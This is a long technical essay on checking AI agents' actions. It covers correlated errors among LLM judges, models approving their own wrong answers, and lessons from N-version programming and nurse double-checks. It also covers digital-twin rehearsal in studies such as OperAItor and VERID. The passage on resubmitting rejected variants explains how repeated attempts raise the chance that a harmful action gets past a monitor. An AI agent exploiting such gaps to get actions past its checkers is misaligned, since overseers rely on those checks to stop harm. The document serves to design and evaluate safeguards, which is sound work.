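Adding more judges doesn't close the gap. Kohli converts the correlation, ρ, into a number of effective votes, k ÷ (1 + (k−1)ρ) for k judges. The nine judges amount to 2.2 effective votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was about as accurate as the whole panel. Some of the shared "errors" are defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most. But Kohli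 finds that difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounts for only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Asking the same judge several times helps even less. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that taking a majority of three to five votes from one model removes random variation, but that further votes add almost nothing because the model keeps making the same errors. Fixed rules have a related weakness. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a rule-based program mark eight answers by one model to the same mathematics question, and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the program's errors. Some of that correlation may come from the difficulty of the question, which Xin doesn't separate out. Still, a rule that misses one way of writing a drain command will miss every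 drain command written that way.

Peng and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict this. They had 18 models judge whether long reports and records of coding agents met written requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The errors of three of the best models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on the reports and 20.6 per cent on the coding records. On the coding records, OpenAI's model treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

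### A model checking its own work

An agent and its checker can also be the same model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. Six models answered the questions, and then each judged, in a fresh session, whether answers were correct. Models accepted their own wrong answers 71.0 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the models were just lenient, Jin and colleagues had each of the six judge the wrong answers of all six. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept between about 70 and 90 per cent of its own. The judges weren't told who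 wrote each answer, so a bias towards answers labelled as their own can't explain the difference. More likely, whatever led a model to a wrong answer also makes that answer look right to it.

Hiding a model's first answer from it doesn't make its second answer independent. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0 per cent of cases. When the model revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, between 66.9 and 96.0 per cent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted.

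Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower check. They had the model name the smallest visible difference between the original answer and a rival answer, then look for that difference without knowing which answer it supported. This overturned 23.9 per cent of the wrongly accepted answers, but also 12.1 per cent of the correct ones.

All six models were small, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71.0 per cent figure doesn't transfer to a large model judging a shell command. But all six favoured their own errors, so it's reasonable to assume by default that other models do too.

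The value of a second check depends on the agent's skill as well as its identity. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. Stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. Stronger judges usually caught more errors, but when the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o as a judge sometimes helped no more than a much smaller model, and neither helped much.

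*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about using a different model as the checker. It measured how improbable one model's answer was by a second model's estimate. On a broad knowledge test, this separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model did not need to be stronger on that test, only different, though a stronger one helped on open-ended questions. These models were also small, and a score of 0.73 is far too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether to delete an archive.

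### Why these findings are compatible

Top models can have a low overlap in their errors and still often agree on wrong answers, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose two models each err on 10 per cent of decisions, with a ρ of 0.2. Under the formula, both err on 2.8 per cent of decisions and at least one errs on 17.2 per cent. Their errors therefore overlap by 2.8 ÷ 17.2, or 16 per cent, the same figure that Peng and colleagues found for the reports. If the two also give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of their shared errors, as in the smaller set that Kim and colleagues studied, they agree on a wrong answer in 1.7 per cent of decisions.

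An overlap of 16 per cent is therefore not a sign of independence. If overlap means the errors both models made as a share of the errors either made, independent judges as accurate as those three would have overlapped by about 4 per cent on the reports and 7 per cent on the coding records. The observed overlaps correspond to a ρ of just over 0.2, close to the 0.24 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives for different models.

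Jin's and Zhou's results concern an agent and its checker, while the formula describes two checkers. Each checker's miss rate already includes the effect of any similarity between that checker and the agent. A classifier might miss 17 per cent of harmful actions in general but far more of those proposed by an agent built on the same model. An unchanged classifier's miss rate can also rise when the company replaces the agent with a better one. The new agent will propose fewer harmful actions, but Zhou's evidence suggests the remaining ones will be harder to spot.

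Nearly all of this evidence comes from exam questions, product labels, images and written requirements. None of these studies measured how often two AI checkers both allow the same irreversible action. Until one does, a company that pairs two good models from different makers should plan for a ρ between about 0.2 and 0.4 rather than zero.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output most versions agreed on. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways used two for signalling. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

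*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference version.

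Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But there were 1,255 tests on which two or more programs failed, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been only about 127 tests on which two or more failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four of the programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Several others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. In the researchers' first analysis, the shared faults appeared at both universities, so separating the teams had not made their mistakes independent.

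Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a later partial replication by Hatton also found that the versions did not fail independently, and theoretical work by Eckhardt and Lee showed that independence cannot be assumed.

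Knight and Leveson's counts show that a second program is useful, even though programs fail together more often than independence predicts. A program picked at random failed on about 702 of the million tests. Two programs picked at random both failed on about 13, where independence predicts 0.4. Adding the second program was a good decision because it removed 98 per cent of the failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

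### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals apply the same idea by requiring two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. The second nurse is supposed to work out the dose alone, but the first nurse often shares the answer and asks the second to confirm it. Researchers call this a primed check.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of those checks were fully independent. Errors were no less frequent or serious after primed checks, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, than after a check by one nurse. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

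When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were less frequent and less serious. This may be because a nurse who asks for help when she is unsure gets a real second opinion, whereas one who only needs a signature may not. The study observed nurses without assigning them to one kind of check, so it can't confirm this explanation. A separate hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, also links double-checking to lower odds that an error causes harm, but it was observational too.

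These studies are good evidence that a primed check adds little, but they provide almost no evidence of how well an independent check works, because nurses so rarely did one.

The reasons are familiar from approval requests. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse on a children's ward said repeating the whole check seemed pointless because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) review 14 studies and list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague among the obstacles. They add that each nurse may rely on the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. They recommend requiring double-checks only in high-risk situations and providing the staff to carry them out. The earlier arithmetic likewise favours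 checking a few irreversible actions properly.

An operator who sees the agent's reasons along with its proposal is primed, as the nurse was. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason.

### Separating the checks in practice

The most useful difference between two checks is usually the information they use. If neither the classifier nor the operator can find out whether a backup exists, both will miss the deletion of the only copy, whichever company made the classifier. Wu and colleagues' checker also needed a report of a command's effects to work well. For a request to drain tank 4, the classifier might receive the request and the supervisor's instruction, while the operator reads the levels of both tanks from the control room. The operator should not get those levels from the agent's summary, because an error in the summary would then affect both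 checks.

The next way to make the second check more independent is to use a different method. The 27 programs had the same faults because their programmers approached the problem in the same way, and Jin's models repeated their errors when they solved the same question again. A useful check tests something else. If the agent worked out that tank 5 can supply the town, a checker that repeats the calculation is likely to repeat any mistake, whereas an interlock only needs to measure the pressure in tank 5. An AI checker can write down what would make the action wrong and look for that, as BlackSwan does. Two methods with opposite weaknesses can even have a lower joint miss rate than two independent ones. With miss rates of 17 per cent each, the joint miss rate would be zero if each method caught every action that the other missed.

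Using a checking model from a different maker is the easiest of the three changes to buy and probably the weakest. In *SynthAVE*, it helped more than giving the same model a new prompt. It matters most when the agent's own model would otherwise be the checker, because Jin and colleagues found that models prefer their own errors. The company has to send its data to another provider, and that provider's model still needs a low miss rate on the company's actions.

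Last, the checker should have nothing to gain from approving. The testers finished sooner if they clicked "allow", and the nurses could not give the medicine without a second signature. If the water company's maintenance supervisor has promised to clean tank 4 this week, someone else should approve the draining, preferably someone who doesn't report to the supervisor. The National Research Council's managerial and financial independence for software checkers had the same purpose. An AI checker has no schedule to keep, but the people who configure it may have one. If the team that runs the agent can relax the checker's rules whenever a block delays its work, the checker will gradually approve more actions, so another team should control those settings.

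## Rehearsing the action in a digital twin

Rehearsing an action in a digital twin checks it by a different method from the agent's. The twin calculates the action's effect from a model of the real system and its latest measurements, without relying on the agent's explanation. For a chemical plant or a town's water mains, this is often the only way to see the effect before taking the action.

### The procedure, step by step

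One common use is fault-tolerant control, or keeping a plant running safely after part of it has failed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. A language model can propose actions but can't carry them out. A validator outside the model judges each proposal, while ordinary controllers keep running the pumps and valves. When the validator is a digital twin, each proposal goes through six steps.

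1. Read the current state. A program collects the latest measurements, valve positions, pump states and known faults.
2. Copy that state into the twin. The faults go in too, so a pump that has failed in the plant has also failed in the twin.
3. Apply the proposed action, including its timing, such as how far a valve opens, how fast and for how long.
4. Run the model forward over a fixed period, called the horizon. This gives a predicted path for every level, pressure and temperature.
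5. Test the path against limits. The whole path has to stay inside them, because a tank that overflows at minute five may look normal again at minute ten.
6. Decide. The program either accepts the action and releases it, or rejects it with reasons and asks the agent for a new proposal. If the attempts or the time run out, a safety system or a person takes over.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version that adds more tests at step 5, such as checking how long the recovery takes, how far a value overshoots its target, and whether a valve would have to move faster than it can. An ordinary program applies these tests, since the simulation outputs numbers.

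The agent has to use the reasons in step 6 to work out what to change, so "the level passes 8.0 m after 11 minutes" is much more useful than "unsafe". The tutorial recommends naming the limit, the size of the breach and the equipment involved, but it gives no measurements of how much this helps.

Sending proposals back also gives the agent more chances to get a harmful action past the check. If the check misses 5 per cent of harmful proposals and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of four variants of the same action gets through is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. The chance is lower if the check treats similar variants alike, but it is still a reason to stop early. The tutorial suggests counting repeated failures of the same kind instead of allowing a fixed number of attempts.

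The state read in step 1 also goes out of date. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a language model control two small electric heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. The model took an average of 34 seconds per decision on the real equipment and 12 seconds on a simulated copy that paused while the model reasoned. The real heaters stayed on while the model reasoned, so the temperatures it had started from no longer matched the current readings, and it needed more attempts.

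### A tank that fills for ten minutes

Suppose one of the water company's tanks has a base of 10 m² and overflows at 8.0 m. The level is steady at 6.0 m, with 0.05 m³/s flowing both in and out. The agent proposes raising the inflow to 0.08 m³/s for ten minutes.

The twin needs one equation for this tank. The level rises by the difference between inflow and outflow, divided by the area of the base:

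level after t seconds = 6.0 + (0.08 − 0.05) × t ÷ 10

After 600 seconds the tank has gained 18 m³ of water, which raises the level by 1.8 m. The twin predicts a level of 7.8 m, which is below 8.0 m, so it passes the action.

If the agent had asked for fifteen minutes, the equation would give a water level of 8.7 m, which is higher than the tank. The water would reach the top after about 11 minutes, and 7 m³ would spill in the remaining four. The twin would reject the request and return those figures, and the agent could then request ten minutes instead.

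Whether the ten-minute request passes depends on how long the simulation runs and how close to the limit the level may come, both of which somebody chose in advance. A simulation that stops at exactly ten minutes shows a safe tank, but the real tank overflows just over a minute later if nobody turns the inflow down again. The simulation should therefore continue past the end of the action, and the agent should submit the increase and the return to 0.05 m³/s as one request. A margin of 0.2 m is enough only if the real valves behave as they do in the twin.

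### What a simulation finds and what a rule finds

A fixed rule could cap the inflow at 0.10 m³/s, but it would allow both the ten-minute request and the fifteen-minute one. It limits only the rate, while overflow also depends on the duration, the outflow and the starting level. A rule for this one tank could include all four factors, but a rule for twenty connected tanks would have to contain a model of the network, which would make it a simulation.

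The tutorial makes the same distinction for process plants. Its "symbolic check" uses a description of the plant's structure to test whether a named valve exists, whether the plant can move from its present mode to the proposed one, and whether the right equipment is on for that mode. This check takes very little compute and catches every violation of a written rule, but it doesn't model how the plant behaves over time. An agent may propose a reactor temperature within the permitted range that the reactor can't get down to because the cooling valve is already fully open, and only a simulation shows this.

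Rules catch things that a simulation can't. These four proposals for the water tank show both cases.

| Proposal | Fixed rules | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Raise inflow for ten minutes | pass | passes, 7.8 m |
| Raise inflow for fifteen minutes | pass | rejects, overflow after 11 minutes |
| Raise inflow for ten minutes while an inspector has the tank locked out | reject, the tank is locked out | passes, 7.8 m |
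| Switch off the overflow alarm, then raise inflow for ten minutes | reject, the agent may not change alarms | passes, 7.8 m |

In the third row, the twin doesn't include the inspector. In the fourth, the simulated water never reaches the alarm level, so the missing alarm doesn't change the prediction. A model of water levels doesn't contain facts about the organisation, such as permission, procedure and the presence of people.

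The tutorial matches the check to the kind of decision. If recovery means choosing among a few operating modes, such as emptying a tank through a bypass pump, a symbolic check is enough. If it means adjusting a temperature or a flow, the action has to be simulated. Recovering from many real faults takes both, first a change of mode and then new settings within it. The program must then track which stage it is in, so that the agent doesn't discard a correct mode because one of its settings failed.

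*From Detection to Action* tested both kinds on simulated plants with two small OpenAI models. The plants were a mixing unit, in which three tanks empty into a fourth, and a reactor that produces its own heat and has a cooling valve. Each model had ten runs on each fault, and a run counted as a success only if the model found an action that passed.

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
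|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The worst case was a cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two further attempts on average and succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs out of ten, and never after its first attempt was rejected. It misjudged what the fault allowed, and the reasons given for the rejections did not correct this. Vyas and colleagues note that any twin used this way can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

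### OperAItor: five validators for one agent

The evidence above doesn't show whether a twin works better than a simpler check. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five ways of validating the same agent's actions. The simulated test plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. It has eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps, each with a spare. It also has eleven protective interlocks that work independently of the agent and that the agent can't switch off. Six of them stop the plant.

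When something goes wrong, the agent receives the measurements, a ranked list of likely faults and facts about the equipment. It may then propose up to three commands at once, or propose doing nothing. A command can change a control loop's target, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. Any command that doesn't exist or is out of range fails immediately. The rest go to one of the five validators. The agent has up to four attempts.

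| Validator | What a proposal needs to pass | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Executability only | nothing more | does not arise |
| Second language model | approval from another call to the same model | no new action |
| Digital twin | a 30-minute run that brings the plant back to normal without crossing a limit or raising a new serious alarm | the best proposal runs, if it beats doing nothing |
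| Deterministic checks | a written record with trusted evidence, the hazard, authority and the right procedure | no new action |
| Deterministic checks with projection | the same record, and a 30-minute run that crosses no limit and keeps most of the safety margin | no new action |

The deterministic checks come from a framework called ADMIT and examine the record the agent submits with its action. For example, a request to open the reactor's blowdown valve, which releases gas, needs evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan. The agent's conclusion about the fault doesn't count as evidence by itself.

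The decision depends on the acceptance test as well as the prediction. The last validator defines a margin as the distance to a limit divided by the normal distance to that limit, and it rejects an action that lowers the smallest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. In the water tank, the normal distance is 2.0 m and the distance at 7.8 m is 0.2 m, so the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.1. This validator would reject the ten-minute filling, which the other test accepts using the same prediction. It would let the level rise only to 6.4 m, which takes a little over two minutes.

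### Twenty faults and 500 runs

The study has 20 scenarios, each starting with a fault ten minutes into the run. Ten have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Seven have two faults and three have three. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran the agent in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault was detectable. In the second, the agent decided once per fault, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or another pump failure. They tested four models this second way. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

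| Validator | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executability only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Deterministic checks | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Checks with projection | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The agent itself accounts for most of the improvement. Over the five columns, the plant would have stopped 90 times out of 100 without an agent, and it stopped 43 times with an unchecked agent. The twin reduced that to 38, the checks with projection to 36, and the deterministic checks alone to 32. With the second language model, the total rose to 46.

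The financial results follow the same pattern, because each stop is assumed to cost $20,000. Without an agent, the 20 scenarios lost $399,000 relative to fault-free operation. GPT-5 nano with repeated decisions recovered $179,000 of that loss without checks, $260,000 with the twin and $135,000 with the second language model. The largest recovery in the study was $265,000, by GPT-5 nano deciding once per fault with deterministic checks.

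### How much harm the validators prevented

The twin made a clear difference only when the agent kept intervening. Two scenarios show why.

In one test, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, and the controller responded by drawing off more liquid. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, whereas it would have stopped at 46 minutes if the agent had done nothing. The agent with the twin reduced the feed rate and raised the temperature target at the top of the column, so the column needed less liquid from the drum. The plant was still running when the leak ended.

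In the other, a valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor lost most of its capacity. The unchecked agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. It got through the fault but upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran low and the plant stopped at around 237 minutes, after the fault had ended. With approval by a second language model, the plant still stopped at around 246 minutes, but with the twin it kept running.

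Either case would be hard to catch with a fixed rule, because each command was within its permitted range. The harm came from a part of the plant the agent wasn't trying to adjust, and a simulation covers all the parts at once.

Agents that decided once per fault had fewer chances to do this kind of damage, and the validators made little difference to three of the four models. The scenarios partly explain this. Nearly every combination failed the same seven, four with a loss of cooling in the condenser and three with a leaking drum. For the four cooling failures, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within limits. A capable agent solved most of the other 13 unaided, usually by starting a spare pump. That left few scenarios in which a good validator could do better than a poor one, so the row of sevens is weak evidence that the validators are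 equally good.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved most, from 13 stops to 7 with deterministic checks. Little of this improvement can have come from blocking harmful actions, because the unchecked model didn't intervene in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. With the checks, the same model started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record and receiving feedback on it steered the model towards a usable command, but they note that the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the checks themselves.

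Each combination ran once, so a difference of a few scenarios may disappear in a second run. The two scenarios above, where the mechanism is visible, support the gap between 9 stops and 5, but there is no such support for the gap between 7 and 8 for Qwen3 8B.

### Recoveries that the validators blocked

Blocking a good action is harmful in a plant that is minutes from stopping, but the study doesn't count how often this happened. It reports only complete outcomes, so it gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate for any of the five validators.

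Some indirect evidence suggests that checks can make outcomes worse. With repeated decisions, the second language model, used as a validator, rejected some proposals that could have helped and approved others that led to a stop, which resulted in two more stops than with no validator. Llama 3.2 3B also had two more stops with this validator. Qwen3 8B had one more stop with deterministic checks than without, and recovered $209,000 instead of $235,000. The deterministic checks mostly rejected records for missing or wrongly ordered procedure steps, or for citing evidence that wasn't in the trusted log, so they can block a good action because its record is faulty.

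With repeated decisions, the twin accepted the first proposal in only 3 per cent of cases, because it required a full return to normal within 30 minutes, and many useful actions only delay a stop or make it less likely. It still had one of the best results, probably because, after rejecting every proposal, it compares each one with doing nothing and runs the best if that is an improvement. When the other validators reject every proposal, they leave the plant to its controllers and interlocks.

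The check with projection has the opposite weakness. It rejects any action whose predicted path crosses a protective limit, even if the plant would cross the same limit sooner without the action. If the plant will fail whatever is done, but one action would delay the failure by twenty minutes, this validator blocks that action. As with unanswered approval requests, this strictness is appropriate for deleting an archive but not for responding to a failing plant or a burst main.

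To measure the missing rates, researchers could take every proposal that a validator rejected, run it on the simulated plant, and count how many would have prevented a stop. The simulator and the records of all the runs are public.

In a small side test, a scripted agent submitted 20 actions that were meant to be inadmissible, such as bypassing a protective interlock or requesting emergency cooling without evidence. The deterministic checks blocked 12 and let 8 through. The best available actions passed in all 20 scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the test doesn't estimate how safe the checks are on other proposals, and 20 invented cases couldn't provide such an estimate.

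### What a simulated plant leaves untested

The plant in this study is also a simulation, and the twin is an exact copy that uses the same equations and starts from the plant's true state, not from sensor readings. Its predictions are therefore as good as possible, except that its input doesn't include future events such as the end of a fault. Five stops out of 20 is better read as what rehearsal can achieve with a perfect model than as what a company should expect.

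The exact copy also contains the correct faults. In a real plant, a person or program has to diagnose the fault before the twin can include it. The diagnosis program that the agent used with most of the models put a true fault at the top of its list in 14 of the 20 scenarios. Rehearsals in a twin that relied on the first entry would have used the wrong fault in the other six.

The test also left out the time decisions take, because the plant's clock stopped while the agent and validator worked. With the twin, a decision took an average of 118 seconds with GPT-5 nano and 405 seconds with Mistral 7B, which ran on a local machine. The failure of one pump stops the plant after about 414 seconds. If the clock had kept running, a Mistral agent that noticed this fault instantly would have had about nine seconds left for its action to take effect. With deterministic checks alone, the same model took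 196 seconds. The twin appeared to tie with the other validators, but it could easily do worse than them when the model is slow and the fault is fast.

The harm counted in the study consists almost entirely of plant stops. The interlocks are designed to stop the plant before anything worse happens, and staff can restart it at an assumed cost of $15,000. Preventing a stop saves money, but the study provides little evidence about actions that nobody can undo. The interlocks would catch such actions in this plant, whereas many other systems have no equivalent protection.

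### VERID: a laboratory robot with a mandatory virtual run

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of real equipment. Google's VERID system sits between an AI agent and a laboratory robot that pipettes liquids. The agent in the tests was a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

VERID's twin holds the position of every item on the robot's work surface, the contents and liquid level of every container, and the number of unused pipette tips. The agent writes its protocol in blocks of code, such as a series of dilutions. Before a block can run on the robot, VERID copies the current state of the twin and executes the block on the copy. The agent can't skip this step. When the agent then sends the block to the robot, VERID checks it again against the live state, in case something has changed.

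The virtual run skips waiting times, so an incubation of an hour costs almost nothing to rehearse. Delley and colleagues list the errors it can catch:

- pipetting into a plate that still has its lid on
- running out of tips or liquid
- drawing air from an empty well
- overfilling a well
- lowering pipettes into a container that is too small for them

In one documented case, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. Eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent immediately changed its plan. It mixed the liquid with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and took its samples in two groups of four.

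The twin's data also showed that the troughs might be too small to dilute the dye enough. Each trough holds 15.7 ml and the plan called for 12 ml of dye solution in each, so the agent could dilute the dye by a factor of at most about 1.3. It couldn't tell whether that was enough without knowing the dye's concentration, so it rewrote the plan to measure that first.

In the same experiment, the approved plan was physically possible but spoiled the measurement, a problem the virtual run did not detect. After the real run, the eighth pipette seemed to deliver about 28 to 47 per cent less dye than the others. The agent designed another test and found that the eighth pipette was fine. The other seven had delivered too much dye, because mixing in the trough had left a film inside their tips, which washed out into the wells and added about 41 per cent. The eighth tip had stayed dry because the agent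 had switched to seven tips to satisfy the simulation.

In another experiment, a series of dilutions should have halved the concentration at each step. Instead of 50 per cent, 68 to 70 per cent of the dye carried over each time, because the pipettes worked at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye settled. A person found the cause from video of the run. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing through the full depth brought each step close to a halving.

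Both misses happened because VERID doesn't model dye that sticks to plastic or sinks in water. Delley and colleagues call it an accounting system, and it tracks volumes, tips and positions exactly. Compared with the acetone plant's twin, it is more like a large set of rules applied to the live state of the laboratory. That makes it fast and predictable, and it suits errors such as collisions and overflows.

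The evidence is still limited. Delley and colleagues describe examples but don't report how many faulty blocks the agent wrote, how many the simulation caught or how many good ones it rejected. They used only food dyes and water, so each mistake wasted a few plates and some time. If the sample were a patient's only tissue, a film of liquid left in a pipette tip could be an irreversible loss, and this simulation would not have flagged the step that caused it.

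### Power grids, computer networks and web pages

Grid operators have rehearsed their actions on computers for decades. Before they take a line out of service, they use software to calculate how the power would spread over the remaining lines and whether any would overload. They usually repeat the calculation with one more line or generator missing, because a grid should survive the loss of any single component. The same calculation can test an AI agent's proposal to open a circuit breaker. The standard version describes the grid after it has settled, so showing the swings in the first seconds requires a more detailed simulation.

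Engineers can test a new network configuration by loading it into an emulated copy of the routers, or by working out from the configuration files which machines could still reach each other. An emulated copy can be closer to the original than a model of a chemical plant, since a router's behaviour comes mostly from software that can also run on other machines. The copy lacks the real traffic and other companies' equipment. The test should always include the engineers' own connection, because a change that cuts it off may also prevent them from reversing the change.

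A web agent, which clicks and types on websites, often has neither a copy nor a model of the site. It can't install a second version of an airline's booking site, for example. Some web agents therefore list a few possible clicks and have a language model describe the page that would probably follow each one. They then score the descriptions and make the most promising click. The language model may be general-purpose or trained on recorded page changes. These agents don't click any of the options on the site until they have chosen one, which is an advantage over trying each option when one might place an order.

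These predictions are based on how websites usually behave. A model trained on thousands of online shops will predict that a "Continue" button leads to a summary page, and will be wrong about the shop where that button charges the card. The PocketOS deletion would have been similarly hard to predict, because nothing in the request showed that Railway's 48-hour delay would not apply. If the same model proposes the click and predicts the resulting page, it may repeat its own mistake, as models did when judging their own answers about medical images.

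In a 2025 heater study, Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature forecasts with the solution of the heater's equations, which gives a rough measure of how far such forecasts can drift. The forecast was 0.09 K too high after 3 seconds, 1.51 K after 15 and 3.31 K after 30. Between 3 and 30 seconds, the true temperature rose by about half a degree, but the model predicted a rise seven times as large. In its calculations, the model sometimes left out heat loss or treated the whole period as a single step. The figures don't carry over to web pages, which behave differently from heaters, and current models are much stronger. The growing error is still a warning, because an agent that plans several clicks ahead builds each prediction on the one before.

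A predicted page is therefore useful for choosing between clicks that the agent can undo. Before the agent clicks a button that pays, sends or deletes something, it needs better evidence, such as the site's own confirmation page or written terms, and a person to review that evidence.

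## How rehearsal fails when the twin differs from reality

The twin predicted that ten minutes of extra inflow would raise the water company's tank to 7.8 m, 0.2 m below the rim. Such a prediction can be wrong because the twin's data are old, its numbers or equations are wrong, or it lacks something that affects the result. An agent that searches many plans for the best prediction makes even modest errors worse. Sometimes someone mistakes the live system for the twin and carries out the intended rehearsal for real.

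### Out-of-date state

Suppose a worker half closes the tank's outlet by hand just before the agent makes its request, and nobody updates the twin. The real outflow drops to 0.025 m³/s, but the twin still assumes 0.05. After ten minutes the level would be:

6.0 + (0.08 − 0.025) × 600 ÷ 10 = 9.3 m

The tank is only 8.0 m high, so it overflows after about six minutes, and 13 m³ of water spills before the ten minutes are up. The twin's equation is correct, and only its outflow value is wrong.

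A much smaller error would also fill the tank to the rim. The top 0.2 m holds 2 m³, so this would happen if the outlet passed 7 per cent less water than it does in the twin.

The half-closed valve is detectable before the agent does anything. At the usual inflow, the real level rises by 15 cm a minute while the twin predicts no change, so anyone who compares the two will notice within a few minutes. But a twin that overwrites its level with each new reading erases this difference. Its next rehearsal starts from the right level but still uses the wrong outflow.

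A twin's data can go out of date in ordinary ways. A controller may report the position it ordered instead of the one the valve reached, or a data link may fail and leave the last reading on the screen. A twin can also fall behind when the system changes quickly. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American research institute, grid operators' assessment tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes or after an event, and rapid switching can outpace them. An agent that acts every 30 seconds on a twin that updates every five minutes may rehearse its tenth action on a twin that does not yet include the first nine.

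### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the interim report *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Earlier that afternoon, out-of-date information about a single power line had disabled the tool meant to rehearse failures.

Grid operators already had a kind of twin. A program called a state estimator combines meter readings with a model of which lines are in service to calculate the most consistent picture of the whole grid. A second program, contingency analysis, starts from that picture and simulates the loss of each important line in turn. If the state estimator can't produce a picture, contingency analysis has no starting point.

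The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw grid reliability in a region that included FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the 2003 blackout began. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a result that doesn't fit the readings, because the model has the wrong status for a line. An analyst turns off the automatic five-minute runs to fix it. |
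| About 13:00 | The analyst gets a good result by hand but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on. |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio trips. |
| About 14:40 | Staff notice that the automatic runs are off and restart them. The estimator fails to solve. |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses the first of three major lines. |
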